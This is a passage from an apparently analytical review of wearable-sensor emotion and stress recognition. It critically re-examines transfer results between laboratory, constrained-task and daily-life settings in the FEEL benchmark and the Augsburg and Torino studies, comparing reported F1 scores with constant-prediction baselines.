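Defenders of emotion signatures can point to Sylvia Kreibig's *Autonomic Nervous System Activity in Emotion* (2010), which reviewed 134 studies and concluded that responses are considerably specific once subtypes of an emotion are separated instead of averaged together. They can also argue that Siegel and colleagues worked with averages from published studies, and that a classifier given each person's full recording might find patterns that those averages hide. For faces, *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide*, by Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), used neural networks to analyse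 about six million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tended to occur in similar situations across world regions. This is good evidence that faces carry information about a person's situation, but weaker evidence about feelings, because nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt.

The meta-analytic evidence is stronger against naming specific emotions than against detecting arousal, since many bodily measures rise when people become emotional. But pleasant excitement raises them too, which is a problem for stress detection. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* (2026), a review of stress measurement in college students, describes a study by van der Mee and colleagues in which Garmin's stress score was associated with positive moods of high and moderate intensity, but not with high-arousal negative moods. People also control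 their expressions, and Can and colleagues note that when someone suppresses a facial expression, the face moves less and signs of sympathetic activity, such as blood pressure, rise, but the person reports feeling the same as before. A face model would then underestimate the emotion, while a wristband would overestimate it.

The two sides imply different things about λ. If emotions have stable signatures, a single model could do well in both the laboratory and daily life, and better sensors and cleaner protocols should bring developers closer to it. If Barrett is right, a signal's meaning depends on the situation, and each new setting can bring its own concept shift. A model would then need information about the situation as well as the body, such as where the wearer is, what they are trying to do and who else is there.

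## Do wearable-sensor models transfer between the three settings?

The main large-scale test of this question is FEEL, a benchmark of 19 wearable datasets that Singh and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Surprisingly, models trained on daily-life recordings reached an F1 of 0.79 on laboratory data and 0.78 on constrained tasks, and models trained on constrained tasks reached 0.88 on daily-life data. The team concludes that varied real-world data make models more robust and that models trained only on laboratory data tend to overfit.

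The published numbers give that conclusion little support. Most of the transfer scores are no better than a model would get by giving the same answer every time, and the 0.79 appears to be a constrained-task score placed in the wrong row. These problems don't show that transfer fails, and a few results suggest that some signal carries over, but FEEL's results don't establish a ranking of the three settings.

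### Nineteen datasets, two labels each

Eleven of the datasets come from laboratories, three from constrained tasks and four from daily life. One more, Unobtrusive, mixes laboratory tests with work at home and belongs to none of the three groups. The daily-life datasets are DAPPER, NURSE (15 hospital nurses during the COVID-19 pandemic), LAUREATE (42 students and two lecturers in classes over a 13-week semester) and ADARP (11 people with alcohol use disorder). DAPPER has 3,001 labelled segments, while ADARP has only 17.

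In the laboratory and constrained datasets, each segment covers one person doing one task. The daily-life recordings have no set tasks, so Singh and colleagues cut them into longer segments around each self-report, typically an hour or more. They computed 15 features from the EDA in each segment and 36 from the PPG, then rescaled every feature from 0 to 1 within each participant. This removes differences in how much participants sweat, but it requires a whole recording from each new user.

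The team then labelled every segment as high or low arousal and as positive or negative valence. It used participants' own ratings of arousal and valence where they existed. For the other data it devised its own rules, which are not always consistent. A stressful event counts as high arousal in NURSE, but in ADARP the team labelled stress as low arousal and anxiety as high to balance the classes.

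Physical exertion is also labelled as emotion in two of the three constrained datasets. In one of them, Exercise, participants took stress tests and cycled. The team labelled the cycling as high arousal and based its valence on effort. Steady cycling at up to 85 revolutions a minute is positive, and anything faster is negative. In the sprint sessions, the first two sprints are positive and the later ones negative. Exercise and ScientISST MOVE, the dataset of everyday movements, together supply 972 of the 1,559 constrained segments. A model that transfers well to this group may therefore be detecting physical effort rather than emotion.

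### The models

Singh and colleagues compared 16 model variants. Two are classical methods that use the computed features: a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which separates the classes with a weighted sum of the features. Four neural networks use the same features, and three others use the raw signal. The remaining seven variants are versions of contrastive language-signal pretraining (CLSP).

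CLSP learns to match bodily signals with sentences. The team had pretrained it on EEVR, its own earlier dataset, in which 37 people watched virtual-reality videos and described what they felt. One network turns each recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for each description. Training moves each recording's embedding closer to that of its own description and further from those of other descriptions.

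After this, the model can classify recordings from a new dataset without any labelled examples from it, which is called zero-shot use. The developer writes one sentence per class. The sentence for high arousal mentions "a strong physical reaction, like a racing heart or tense body". The model embeds the recording and both sentences, then picks the class whose sentence embedding is closer to the recording's.

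Zero-shot use depends heavily on the wording of those sentences, so the team also fine-tuned the model. It froze the text network and placed a series of trainable vectors, v₁ to v_M, in front of each class sentence. A small additional network reads the embedding of the recording x and produces a correction π(x), which is added to every vector:

vₘ(x) = vₘ + π(x)

The prompt therefore adapts to each recording, and the new dataset needs labels but no written descriptions. The team built two versions of this additional network, one with ordinary layers and 16 vectors and one with convolutional layers and 24 vectors. They trained each version on 5%, 25% or 50% of the training examples, which gives six fine-tuned variants plus the zero-shot one. In the transfer tests, those percentages refer to the source data, so the models are still trained without target labels.

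Within single datasets, the pretrained models did best most often. Singh and colleagues report that CLSP had the top F1 in 71 of 114 comparisons (19 datasets, two labels, and EDA, PPG or both), though their breakdown by variant adds up to 73, of which 14 are zero-shot. Networks trained on the raw signal had the top F1 in only three.

### The published transfer scores

For the transfer tests, the team kept nine trained models: the random forest, LDA, a simple neural network on the computed features, and the six fine-tuned CLSP variants. It trained each on all the datasets from one setting and tested it on another. The tables below give the best F1 for EDA, PPG and both signals together, in that order. Where the training and test settings are the same, the scores come from leave-one-dataset-out tests.

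**Arousal**

| Trained on | Tested on laboratory | Tested on constrained | Tested on daily life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.44 / 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.59 / 0.69 / 0.72 |
| Constrained | 0.56 / 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.65 / 0.59 / 0.73 |
| Daily life | 0.72 / 0.57 / 0.71 | 0.68 / 0.51 / 0.64 | 0.49 / 0.48 / 0.46 |
| CLSP zero-shot | 0.58 / 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.74 / 0.27 / 0.40 | 0.65 / 0.31 / 0.52 |

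**Valence**

| Trained on | Tested on laboratory | Tested on constrained | Tested on daily life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory | 0.54 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.76 / 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.64 / 0.76 |
| Constrained | 0.66 / 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.63 / 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.76 / 0.70 / 0.88 |
| Daily life | 0.79 / 0.69 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.41 / 0.41 / 0.42 |
| CLSP zero-shot | 0.67 / 0.28 / 0.36 | 0.79 / 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.77 / 0.50 / 0.49 |

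Singh and colleagues take the high scores in the bottom left as a sign that "diverse, in-the-wild datasets enhance model robustness". They attribute the 0.88 score to well-structured tasks with moderate variability, and describe transfer from the laboratory as moderate but inconsistent. They repeat the 0.79 and 0.78 scores in a related abstract, *FEEL: Modeling Physiological Diversity for Robust Emotion Recognition*.

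They also grouped the datasets by device and by type of label. Models trained on laboratory-grade sensors reached 0.81 on DAPPER's custom wristband and 0.73 on the Empatica E4. Models trained on the E4 reached 0.82 on DAPPER but only 0.62 on laboratory devices. Training on expert labels gave up to 0.76 on self-reports, while training on stimulus labels gave at most 0.63. But DAPPER is the only dataset in the custom-wristband group, and ForDigitStress is the only one in the expert-label group, so results for either group could reflect peculiarities of that dataset and are weak evidence about devices or labels in general.

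### Why transfer looks better than staying put

Oddly, the models in the tables mostly do worse in the setting they were trained in than in a different one. Models trained on daily-life data score 0.79 for valence on laboratory data and 0.42 on other daily-life data. Within-setting scores range from 0.41 to 0.65, and most cross-setting scores are higher.

Singh and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that daily-life datasets vary a great deal among themselves and that laboratory models may pick up biases of their own group. A more likely explanation is that the two kinds of score are not comparable, because the same pattern appears when the team divides participants by gender. For valence, models trained on men score up to 0.71 on women, while models trained on women score at most 0.55 on other women. There is no obvious reason why a model would learn more about women from men's data than from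 women's.

The cross-setting and within-setting figures differ in at least two ways. The cross-setting figure is the best result from nine models, while the within-setting figure is the better result from two, the random forest and the simple neural network. The cross-setting tests also pool all the target datasets, while the within-setting figure is an average over held-out datasets. Large datasets therefore dominate the pooled score, but ADARP's 17 segments count as much in the average as DAPPER's 3,001.

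The team describes no separate validation data, and the tables report the highest F1 that any of the nine models achieved on the test data. This inflates the scores by more than luck alone would. Choosing the model on separate validation data would have avoided the problem. Choosing the highest F1 also tends to select whichever model predicts "positive" most often.

The two kinds of score may use different versions of F1. On constrained valence with both signals, the within-setting random forest had 69.64% accuracy and an F1 of 0.65. If its accuracy was similar on all three constrained datasets, its average F1 for the larger class would be at least about 0.70. So the team probably averaged F1 over both classes here, though it clearly did not do so elsewhere.

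### F1 for one class only

The LAUREATE results show that, in most of the benchmark, the team calculated F1 for only one class instead of averaging over both. All six fine-tuned CLSP variants have 26.13% accuracy for arousal from EDA, and an F1 of exactly zero. LAUREATE has 718 high-arousal segments and 254 low-arousal ones, and 254 out of 972 is 26.13%, so the models must have labelled every segment "low arousal". An F1 averaged over both classes would have been 0.21, because the models found every low-arousal segment. A score of zero means that the team counted only the high-arousal class.

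For valence, the same check on other datasets shows that the scored class is DAPPER's larger one, with 2,694 segments against 307 in the other class. As the first section showed, a model that always outputs the scored class gets an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is that class's share of the data. On DAPPER that is 0.946. The best model Singh and colleagues tried on DAPPER reached 0.944, using both signals and half of the training examples. They rank this result among the strongest for valence and credit DAPPER's timely self-reports.

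On ADARP, the best valence F1 from EDA is 0.30, by zero-shot CLSP, with 17.64% accuracy. Three of ADARP's 17 segments belong to the scored class, so a model that put all 17 in that class would also get 17.6% accuracy and an F1 of 0.30.

In 20 of the 38 combinations of dataset and label, the best published F1 is below what the constant model would get on the listed class counts. The comparison is rough because the team averaged many of its scores over participants, which would usually make the constant model's F1 a little lower too. A model that scores below the constant model may still have some skill, since predicting "negative" when the signal supports it can lower F1 while making the model more useful. But a high F1 on these datasets is not evidence that a model has used the signal at all.

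### The 0.79

Accuracy and F1 together reveal much more than either does alone. Let A be the accuracy, F the F1 of the scored class, and t the share of all test segments that are true positives, meaning that they belong to the scored class and the model says so. Every false positive or false negative is an error, so together they make up a share 1 − A. Then

F = 2t / (2t + 1 − A), which gives t = F(1 − A) / (2(1 − F))

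This assumes that the team computed both numbers on one pooled test set, and did not average them over datasets or people.

In their supplement, Singh and colleagues report 67.03% accuracy alongside the F1 score of 0.79 for transfer from daily life to the laboratory. Together, these figures imply that nearly all the model's correct answers were for one class. Correct answers for that class make up about 62% of the test segments, compared with only about 5% for the other class.

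But this result can't have come from the laboratory data. It requires 62% of the test segments to be true positives, and according to the published counts, the larger valence class makes up only 53% of laboratory segments.

Two sets of rows appear to have been swapped, which would explain the discrepancy. Each accuracy is a whole number of correct answers divided by the size of the test set, so a list of accuracies can be used to work out that size. In the EDA rows for CLSP models trained on daily life and listed as tested on the laboratory, all 12 accuracies fit a test set of 1,559 segments, which is the size of the constrained group. The 67.03% accuracy is 1,045 correct out of 1,559. In the rows listed as tested on constrained tasks, only two of the 12 accuracies fit that size, about as many as expected by chance. The PPG results show the same pattern with a constrained test set of 1,317,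 and so do the results for both signals, within rounding.

The check also supports the assumption of a pooled test set, since averages over datasets would not fall on fractions of 1,559.

The 0.79 is unremarkable as a score on constrained tasks. The larger valence class makes up 1,027 of the 1,559 segments, so the constant model, which always predicts that class, would get 65.9% accuracy and an F1 of 0.79. The best model trained on daily life got 18 more segments right than the constant model. It correctly classified roughly 94% of the larger class and 15% of the smaller one, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 54%. Zero-shot CLSP, which was not trained on any of FEEL's 19 datasets, also scored 0.79 and got one more segment right than the constant model.

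The exchange does not affect the F1 of 0.78 for transfer to constrained tasks, because that score comes from a random forest. This model is even closer to giving the same answer for every segment. Given its accuracy of 64.47%, true negatives make up between 0% and 3% of the test segments, depending on how the F1 was rounded.

With the rows corrected, the best EDA model trained on daily-life data and tested on laboratory data has an F1 of 0.68 for valence, while the constant model would get 0.69. For arousal, the corrected best EDA scores are 0.62 on laboratory data and 0.72 on constrained tasks, compared with 0.64 and 0.76 for the constant model.

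### The 0.88

The highest score in the setting tables, 0.88 for valence on daily-life data, comes from a random forest trained on constrained tasks with both signals. Given its accuracy of 79.54%, this score means that true positives were about 75% of the test segments and true negatives were again only about 5%.

The published F1 of 0.88 is within the range the constant model would get, 0.86 to 0.91. The range depends on the larger valence class's share of the test set, which can't be taken directly from the published counts. Those counts list 4,282 daily-life segments, but the accuracies for these tests are consistent with a test set of 3,592. DAPPER supplies 3,001 of those segments (84%), and its larger valence class alone makes up 75% of the test set. If the test set also includes every listed segment of that class from NURSE, LAUREATE and ADARP, the class's share rises to 84%.

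The laboratory-trained model scores 0.76, well below it. Its accuracy is 63.11%, and its balanced accuracy works out to roughly 45% to 53%, which is chance level.

| Valence transfer, rows corrected | Signals | Best F1 | Accuracy | Constant model: F1 | Constant model: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory to constrained | EDA | 0.76 | 64.2% | 0.79 | 65.9% |
| Daily life to constrained | EDA | 0.79 | 67.0% | 0.79 | 65.9% |
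| Daily life to laboratory | EDA | 0.68 | 53.4% | 0.69 | 52.9% |
| Constrained to laboratory | Both | 0.68 | 53.1% | 0.69 | 52.9% |
| Laboratory to daily life | Both | 0.76 | 63.1% | 0.86–0.91 | 75–84% |
| Constrained to daily life | Both | 0.88 | 79.5% | 0.86–0.91 | 75–84% |

The figures for the constant model on laboratory data assume that the test set had the published class balance.

The best F1 scores rise from the laboratory to constrained tasks to daily life, but so do the scores of a model that has learned nothing, because the classes become more imbalanced. The larger valence class makes up 53% of the laboratory segments, 66% of the constrained-task segments, and at least 75% of the daily-life segments in the tests with both signals. F1 scores alone therefore don't show that daily life is the easiest setting to predict.

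Even the gap between the random forests trained on constrained and on laboratory data (79.5% against 63.1%) may have little to do with emotion. The pooled test set mixes datasets with very different class balances. One class makes up 90% of DAPPER but 15% of NURSE. A model could beat chance just by telling the two datasets apart, perhaps from the sensor or recording length. Separate scores for DAPPER and NURSE would show whether this happened.

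### Copied and impossible numbers

The published results show other signs of trouble besides the exchanged rows. Random forests trained on laboratory data and on daily-life data have identical scores for valence on constrained tasks with EDA: 64.21% accuracy and an F1 of 0.76. Both classified 1,001 of the 1,559 segments correctly. This could be a coincidence, but other repeats almost certainly aren't. For PPG, the random forest, LDA and the simple neural network each have exactly the same results when trained on stimulus labels as when trained on self-reports. The test groups also differ in half of these rows.

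Several WESAD results seem to belong to MAUS, a dataset of memory tests. In the supplement by Singh and colleagues, the two datasets have the same F1 scores for arousal from EDA, up to rounding, for all nine models trained from scratch, while most of the accuracies differ. The highest of these scores, 0.83, is also published as WESAD's best for EDA, but it is paired with an accuracy of 55.76%. At that accuracy, F1 can't exceed 0.72. True positives are correct answers, so their share of all predictions can't exceed the accuracy A, which limits F1 to at most 2A / (1 + A). The same limit applies when both scores are averaged over participants.

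The same limit rules out one of the headline results on labels. Singh and colleagues highlight an F1 of 0.87 for a CLSP model trained on self-reports and tested on expert labels, but its listed accuracy of 47.85% allows an F1 of at most 0.65. LDA reached an F1 of 0.87 in the same test with an accuracy of 78.84%, which is within the limit, so the general finding may still hold.

On ForDigitStress, the random forest's F1 for arousal with both signals rises from 0.41 in the supplement to 0.99 in the paper, after the team applied SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of the rarer class by interpolating between real ones. If the team applied SMOTE to the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test data, some training examples would be built partly from test examples, which would inflate the score. The paper doesn't say whether SMOTE came before or after the split. No transfer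 score depends on the 0.99, but ForDigitStress's rank as the best dataset for arousal does.

The class counts also have problems. Under the team's labelling rule, every high-arousal segment in MAUS has negative valence, but the published table lists 352 high-arousal segments and 352 *positive* ones. The valence headings are probably reversed. If so, most of DAPPER's segments have positive valence, which contradicts the team's remark that in-the-wild data contain more negative valence. The same rule links arousal to valence in three other stress datasets (NURSE, UBFC-Phys and VerBIO), but their arousal and valence counts don't match whether or not the headings are reversed.

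These errors don't all skew the results in the same direction, and most affect only one entry each. The swapped rows matter most because the paper's main conclusion depends on them.

### Data quality

Singh and colleagues also ran automatic detectors for artefacts, which are distortions caused by movement or poor sensor contact. They report that daily-life and exercise datasets tend to contain more artefacts. The EDA results partly fit this pattern. The detector flagged 69% of ADARP and 51% of Exercise, but it flagged only 7% of DAPPER and 99% of CASE, in which people sat watching videos in a laboratory.

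The PPG artefact figures can't measure signal quality. The detector flagged 100% of the PPG in four datasets (NURSE, MAUS, CASE and ADARP) as artefacts and 0% in three others (UBFC-Phys, PhyMER and CLAS). MAUS should have some of the cleanest PPG in the collection, because participants sat still for memory tests with a clinical sensor on a finger. The detector also flagged 92% of the PPG in WESAD, yet the simple neural network reached 80% accuracy for arousal from WESAD's PPG alone.

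One possible cause is the window length. The team gave the detector 60 samples at a time from every sensor. The E4 records PPG 64 times a second, so 60 samples last less than a second and often contain no complete heartbeat. Differences in sampling rate and signal format would then determine whether the detector accepted or rejected a whole dataset. These percentages therefore can't show that noisy signals make transfer hard.

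### What survives

The best-supported transfer result comes from the comparison of label types. A random forest trained on EDA from the seven stimulus-labelled datasets, five of them from laboratories, reached 79.89% accuracy and an F1 of 0.87 for valence on ForDigitStress, the mock job interviews. Always predicting the larger class would give 73.8% and 0.85. The random forest correctly classified roughly 90% of the larger class and half of the smaller one, giving a balanced accuracy of about 70%.

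The test set is a single dataset with a known class balance, so the model can't have gained by telling datasets apart. The result comes from the best of nine models, chosen on the test data. An advantage of six percentage points on 587 segments would still be large for luck alone, although segments from the same person are not independent. The result suggests that something learned mainly in laboratories can carry over to a job interview in another country, recorded on another device. Several of the training datasets also contain stress tests, so the interview may not differ much from the training data.

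There is weaker evidence of transfer to daily life. With EDA alone, a random forest trained on constrained tasks had 65.04% accuracy and an F1 of 0.76 for valence. The test set has only 1,905 segments. One model's true positives make up at least 59% of the set and another's true negatives at least 39%, so about 60% of the segments are positive. A model that always predicted positive would therefore get 60% accuracy and an F1 of about 0.75. The random forest's F1 is hardly better, but its balanced accuracy of about 58% is above chance. However, the test set again pools DAPPER, NURSE and the other two datasets, and the model may have benefited from the differences between them.

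Comparisons of models within a single dataset are less affected, because all the models use the same labels. Models did much better with hand-designed features than with raw signals, even where the classes were balanced. The simple neural network using computed features classified arousal from PPG in WESAD with 80% accuracy, while the networks using raw signals reached about 40%. A network probably can't learn to extract heart rate variability from a few hundred training segments, but these results are little evidence of what it could do with far more data.

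The best evidence for the claim about varied, in-the-wild data comes from recognising arousal from EDA on constrained tasks. With the rows corrected, models trained on daily-life data reached an F1 of 0.72 and up to 63.8% accuracy, while models trained on laboratory data reached at most 0.44 and 48.4%. A model that always predicts the same class would get an F1 of 0.76 and 61.7% accuracy. The most accurate daily-life model recognised roughly 46% of the high-arousal segments and 93% of the low-arousal ones, a balanced accuracy of about 69%.

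That is well above chance, but the other eight models trained on daily life reached a balanced accuracy of about 55% at most. The successful model may also have benefited from distinguishing between datasets. A model that labelled every ForDigitStress segment high arousal and every other segment low would get 65.4% accuracy and the same balanced accuracy of 69%. With PPG alone, the order is reversed, and laboratory training gives the higher F1 (0.67 versus 0.57).

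The design also doesn't separate the effect of the data's variety from the effect of its amount. The laboratory group has 11 datasets and 13,317 segments, three times as many segments as the daily-life group. It includes videos, speeches, arithmetic and surveillance work, and by most measures is the more varied group.

Singh and colleagues have published their code, so anyone with access to the datasets could settle most of this without collecting new data. Doing so would require choosing each model using the source data, reporting how often it recognises each class, giving results separately for every target dataset, and comparing them with those of a model trained on that dataset.

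## What happens when stress detectors move from the laboratory to daily life?

Stress detectors usually do worse outside the laboratory. *Machine learning-based automatic stress detection* (Calza-Metre and Borzì, 2026) cites reviews that put typical accuracy at 70% to 90% in the laboratory and 60% to 80% in daily life. The accuracy lost by transferring a model, however, is the difference between a model trained on laboratory data and one trained on daily-life data when both are tested on the same daily-life data.

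Few studies measure how differently stress detectors perform in the laboratory and in daily life. The best recent evidence suggests that a network pretrained in the laboratory does about as well as one pretrained in daily life, if the developer then fits a classifier to labelled data from the new setting. Without such labels, transferred models often score no higher than a model that always gives the same answer.

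### The Augsburg study: an encoder from one setting, labels from the other

Apart from FEEL, the main recent test of both directions comes from the University of Augsburg. In *Cross-Dataset Generalizability Analysis of Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning for Stress Recognition*, Can, Benouis and André (2026) used three laboratory datasets and two from daily life:

| Dataset | Setting | People | What the labels record |
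| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WESAD | Laboratory | 15 | Stress test or another phase |
| VERBIO | Laboratory | 55 | Stress while giving short talks |
| AffectHRI | Laboratory | 146 | Arousal while dealing with a robot |
| SWEET | Daily life, five days | 179 | Self-reported stress |
| LD | Daily life, one week | 14 | Self-reported stress, every three hours |

The team first trained an encoder on unlabelled recordings from one dataset. The encoder is a neural network that turns each window of skin conductance, PPG, skin temperature and movement into 64 numbers. The team then added a simple classifier and trained it on labelled recordings from the other dataset, holding out one participant at a time for testing.

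Only the encoder moves from one setting to the other. The rule that decides which of its outputs count as stress comes from the target data, which makes the test much easier than it would be for a model trained without target labels.

| Encoder pretrained on | Tested on | Type of network | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VERBIO (laboratory) | WESAD (laboratory) | CNN–Transformer | 0.964 |
| AffectHRI (laboratory) | WESAD (laboratory) | CNN–Transformer | 0.948 |
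| VERBIO (laboratory) | SWEET (daily life) | CNN | 0.901 |
| WESAD (laboratory) | SWEET (daily life) | CNN | 0.895 |
| VERBIO (laboratory) | LD (daily life) | CNN | 0.761 |
| WESAD (laboratory) | LD (daily life) | CNN | 0.758 |
| LD (daily life) | WESAD (laboratory) | TCN | 0.964 |
| SWEET (daily life) | WESAD (laboratory) | TCN | 0.944 |

A CNN, or convolutional network, detects short patterns in the signal. A TCN is a version that covers longer stretches, and the CNN–Transformer adds a component that relates distant parts of the window to each other. The paper describes its metric as weighted F1, an average of the two classes' F1 scores that gives more weight to the more common class.

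Judging by these scores, stress detectors transfer less well into daily life than out of it, but the target dataset affects the scores far more than the source does. Scores on WESAD are at least 0.94 whatever data the encoder learned from, while scores on LD are about 0.76.

LD is just as hard for models trained on daily-life data. In *Application of Multimodal Self-Supervised Architectures for Daily Life Affect Recognition*, Can, Benouis and colleagues (2025) trained and tested several networks on LD without any laboratory data, and the best reached 0.757. Encoders trained on laboratory data did no worse, so the move to daily life does not itself seem to have lowered performance. The comparison is rough because the 2025 paper tested on a fifth of the participants, or about three people for LD.

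In the other direction, pretraining on another dataset also lowers the score only slightly. The CNN–Transformer scored 0.976 when trained and tested on WESAD alone, slightly higher than after pretraining on VERBIO or AffectHRI. When it was pretrained on VERBIO with the stress labels, it scored 0.971. WESAD is an easy target and LD a difficult one, but the study gives no reason to think that transfer itself is harder in one direction than the other.

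Can and colleagues go further and conclude that daily-life data provided the strongest pretraining, with LD slightly ahead of VERBIO. This ranking rests on scores of 0.9641 for LD and 0.9638 for VERBIO, which come from different types of network. VERBIO scored higher when the network was the same, with 0.994 against LD's 0.984 using the CNN and 0.992 against 0.990 using the deeper ResNet34.

The researchers attribute LD's success to its scale and diversity, which is odd because LD covers 14 students and SWEET covers 179 people. LD does contain more data points. It has four samples a second, or about 14 million time points from 989 hours, whereas SWEET has one sample a minute and so at most about 1.3 million. If LD really is the better source, the amount of data explains this at least as well as its diversity.

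### What the scores are worth

About 73% of LD is labelled relaxed, so a model that always predicted "relaxed" would have a weighted F1 of 0.62. A score of 0.76 is clearly better, but still far from what a useful detector would need. If the model reports stress as often as stress occurs, a score of 0.76 means that it catches about 56% of the stressed windows and that 44% of its alarms are false.

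The high scores on WESAD are weak evidence that the encoders learned something general about stress. The team trained the classifier for only one pass over the target data, so that the result would mainly reflect the encoder. But the windows overlap so heavily that a single pass includes each moment of the recording about 240 times. Repeating the procedure with an encoder whose weights are random would be a fair check.

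Another problem is that, according to the paper, the team removed everything faster than 0.5 cycles a second from the PPG signal. A pulse of 60 beats a minute is one cycle a second, so the filter would have removed most of the heartbeat, leaving the encoder mainly with skin conductance, temperature, movement and slow drifts in the PPG.

With VERBIO pretraining and only one sensor at a time, F1 on WESAD fell to between 0.72 and 0.82. Always giving the same answer would score roughly 0.68, estimated from the length of each phase. Combining the sensors may have worked so well because they capture different aspects of stress. The combined signals may also have reflected how long the participant had been wearing the wristband and whether they were gesturing while talking.

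SWEET has a different problem, because its heart data come at only one sample a minute and the team reduced the other signals to match. The encoder takes 240 samples at once, which cover one minute in the other datasets but four hours in SWEET, as Can and colleagues explain in the 2025 paper. If the 2026 study kept this arrangement, a pattern that lasted ten seconds in the laboratory would correspond to one that lasts 40 minutes in SWEET. A bodily reaction to public speaking is unlikely to look the same on both scales, so the 0.90 probably comes more from training the classifier on SWEET's labels than from anything learned in the laboratory.

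The 2025 paper reports a score of 0.978 on SWEET without laboratory data. The fall to 0.90 is the largest apparent loss from transfer in the Augsburg results, but either the mismatch in time or the different ways of dividing participants could explain it.

### The Torino study: with and without target labels

Calza-Metre and Borzì, at the Politecnico di Torino, trained models on one dataset and tested them on another without further training, a step the Augsburg design leaves out. They then repeated the test after fine-tuning the models on labelled data from participants in the second dataset.

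All four datasets use the Empatica E4 wristband, so a change of device can't explain a failure to transfer between them. Two were collected in laboratories: WESAD, and a dataset by Campanella and colleagues in which 29 people built Lego models, did mental arithmetic and presented their CVs. The other two are VERBIO and AffectiveRoad. For AffectiveRoad, nine people drove a 31-kilometre route around Tunis while an experimenter in the back seat rated their stress. None of the four was collected in daily life, but AffectiveRoad comes closest because its participants drove in real traffic.

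The paper's scores must be F1 for the stress class alone, although it describes them as macro-F1, the plain average over both classes. Several models trained on VERBIO score exactly 0.000 on every other dataset, which the paper explains by a bias towards the majority class, "no stress". A model with that bias would still get some "no stress" cases right, so its macro-F1 would be above zero. The zeros in FEEL's results for LAUREATE likewise make sense only if the F1 counts a single class.

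A second oddity supports this reading. Logistic regression scores 0.477 on VERBIO whether it was trained on WESAD, Campanella or AffectiveRoad, with the same spread between participants each time. All three models evidently predicted stress every time, since about 32% of the VERBIO data is labelled as stress and always predicting stress would give an F1 of about 0.48.

This gives a floor for each dataset. The table shows the best result on each target, with the source in brackets:

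| Target | Trained on the target | Transferred, no target labels | Transferred and fine-tuned | Always "stress" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WESAD | 0.958 | 0.719 (Campanella) | 0.935 (VERBIO) | 0.53 |
| Campanella | 0.828 | 0.768 (WESAD) | 0.814 (VERBIO) | 0.83 |
| VERBIO | 0.742 | 0.585 (Campanella) | 0.736 (Campanella) | 0.48 |
| AffectiveRoad | 0.693 | 0.668 (Campanella) | 0.667 (Campanella) | 0.66 |

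The last column is an estimate based on published class shares where they exist and, for Campanella, on the session timetable. That study averages its scores over participants, which would make the floor slightly lower.

Transfer from Campanella to WESAD is the one clear success without target labels. Both datasets include arithmetic and a social task, which fits the advice of Prajod and colleagues to match the type of stressor. The result for VERBIO is also above the constant answer, though each figure in that column is the best of 18 source-model combinations, chosen on the test data. On AffectiveRoad, the best transferred model only equals the constant answer. On Campanella, both the best transferred model and the best model trained on Campanella itself score below the constant answer, so F1 on that dataset is weak evidence for or against transfer.

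Labels from the target dataset greatly improve performance. A CNN trained on VERBIO scored 0.501 on WESAD, below the floor, but 0.935 after fine-tuning on WESAD participants. The Augsburg encoder reached 0.964 on the same pair of datasets, also with a classifier trained on WESAD labels. The metrics and networks differ, but the Augsburg score would probably have been far lower without those labels.

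On all four targets, however, the best fine-tuned model fell just short of the best model trained on the target alone, although training first on another dataset did help some of the weaker models. Judging by these tests, a developer who already has labelled data from the new setting has little to gain from the laboratory data. Transfer is most likely to be useful when labels are scarce, but neither study varied the number of labelled participants to test this.

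The Torino results again show no difference between directions. The best model scored 0.591 against a floor of 0.66 from WESAD to AffectiveRoad, and 0.459 against a floor of 0.53 in the reverse direction, falling short by about 0.07 both times. As with FEEL, scores below the floor don't rule out some skill, but they provide no evidence of it.

Calza-Metre and Borzì recommend models with hand-designed features when no target labels are available, because the CNN's performance dropped more in transfer. When trained on WESAD and tested on AffectiveRoad, the CNN had an F1 of only 0.268, compared with 0.591 for logistic regression. Raw-signal networks may depend more on the details of one recording setup. But some of the simple models labelled almost everything as stress, which raises this F1, so balanced accuracy would be a fairer basis for the recommendation.

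### From cStress to SWEET

Researchers have known for more than a decade that stress detectors are less accurate outside the laboratory. Hovsepian and colleagues published cStress in 2015 as a step towards a standard method. It combined heart, breathing and movement signals, screened them for quality and passed the computed features to a classifier. According to Calza-Metre and Borzì, the team tested cStress on 24 people in a laboratory and on 20 people over a week of daily life, with prompted self-reports as the labels. Can, Gokay and colleagues (2020), surveying earlier work in *How Laboratory Experiments Can Be Exploited for Monitoring Stress in the Wild*, give its accuracy as about 90% in the laboratory and 72% in daily life.

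Gjoreski and colleagues studied the problem with wrist-worn devices in 2016 and 2017. Their laboratory-trained detector reached 83% in the laboratory and 76% in daily life. Li and colleagues (2018) trained a model on people doing mental arithmetic and tested it on new people in the field. The correlation between predicted and reported stress fell from 0.72 to 0.56. This is in some ways the most encouraging early result, because a model could not achieve such a correlation by always predicting the same stress level. But the field study seems to have included arithmetic tasks too, which would make stress easier to predict than in ordinary life.

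Smets and colleagues (2018) then showed that adding participants alone would not solve the problem. They recorded 1,002 people in daily life, but a random forest trained on heart rate variability reached an F1 of only 0.43 in distinguishing three levels of stress. Random guessing among three equally common levels would give 0.33. Because the team trained and tested in the same setting, the low score reflects the difficulty of detecting stress in daily life rather than a loss from transfer.

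SWEET, the dataset in the Augsburg study, is a subset of these recordings. Better networks alone are unlikely to explain the rise from 0.43 to 0.978 on data from the same project. The later work uses four-hour windows and two classes instead of three, and Can and colleagues name the long windows as a likely reason for the high scores. A four-hour average may be enough to track stress over a week, but it is too coarse to alert the wearer to stress during a meeting.

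### Does laboratory training beat daily-life training?

In a 2020 study, Can and colleagues, then at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, surprisingly concluded that models for detecting stress in daily life are better trained on laboratory data. This result would be important if it held, because the study had the rare advantage of testing the same 14 students in both settings, with the same E4 wristband and questionnaire.

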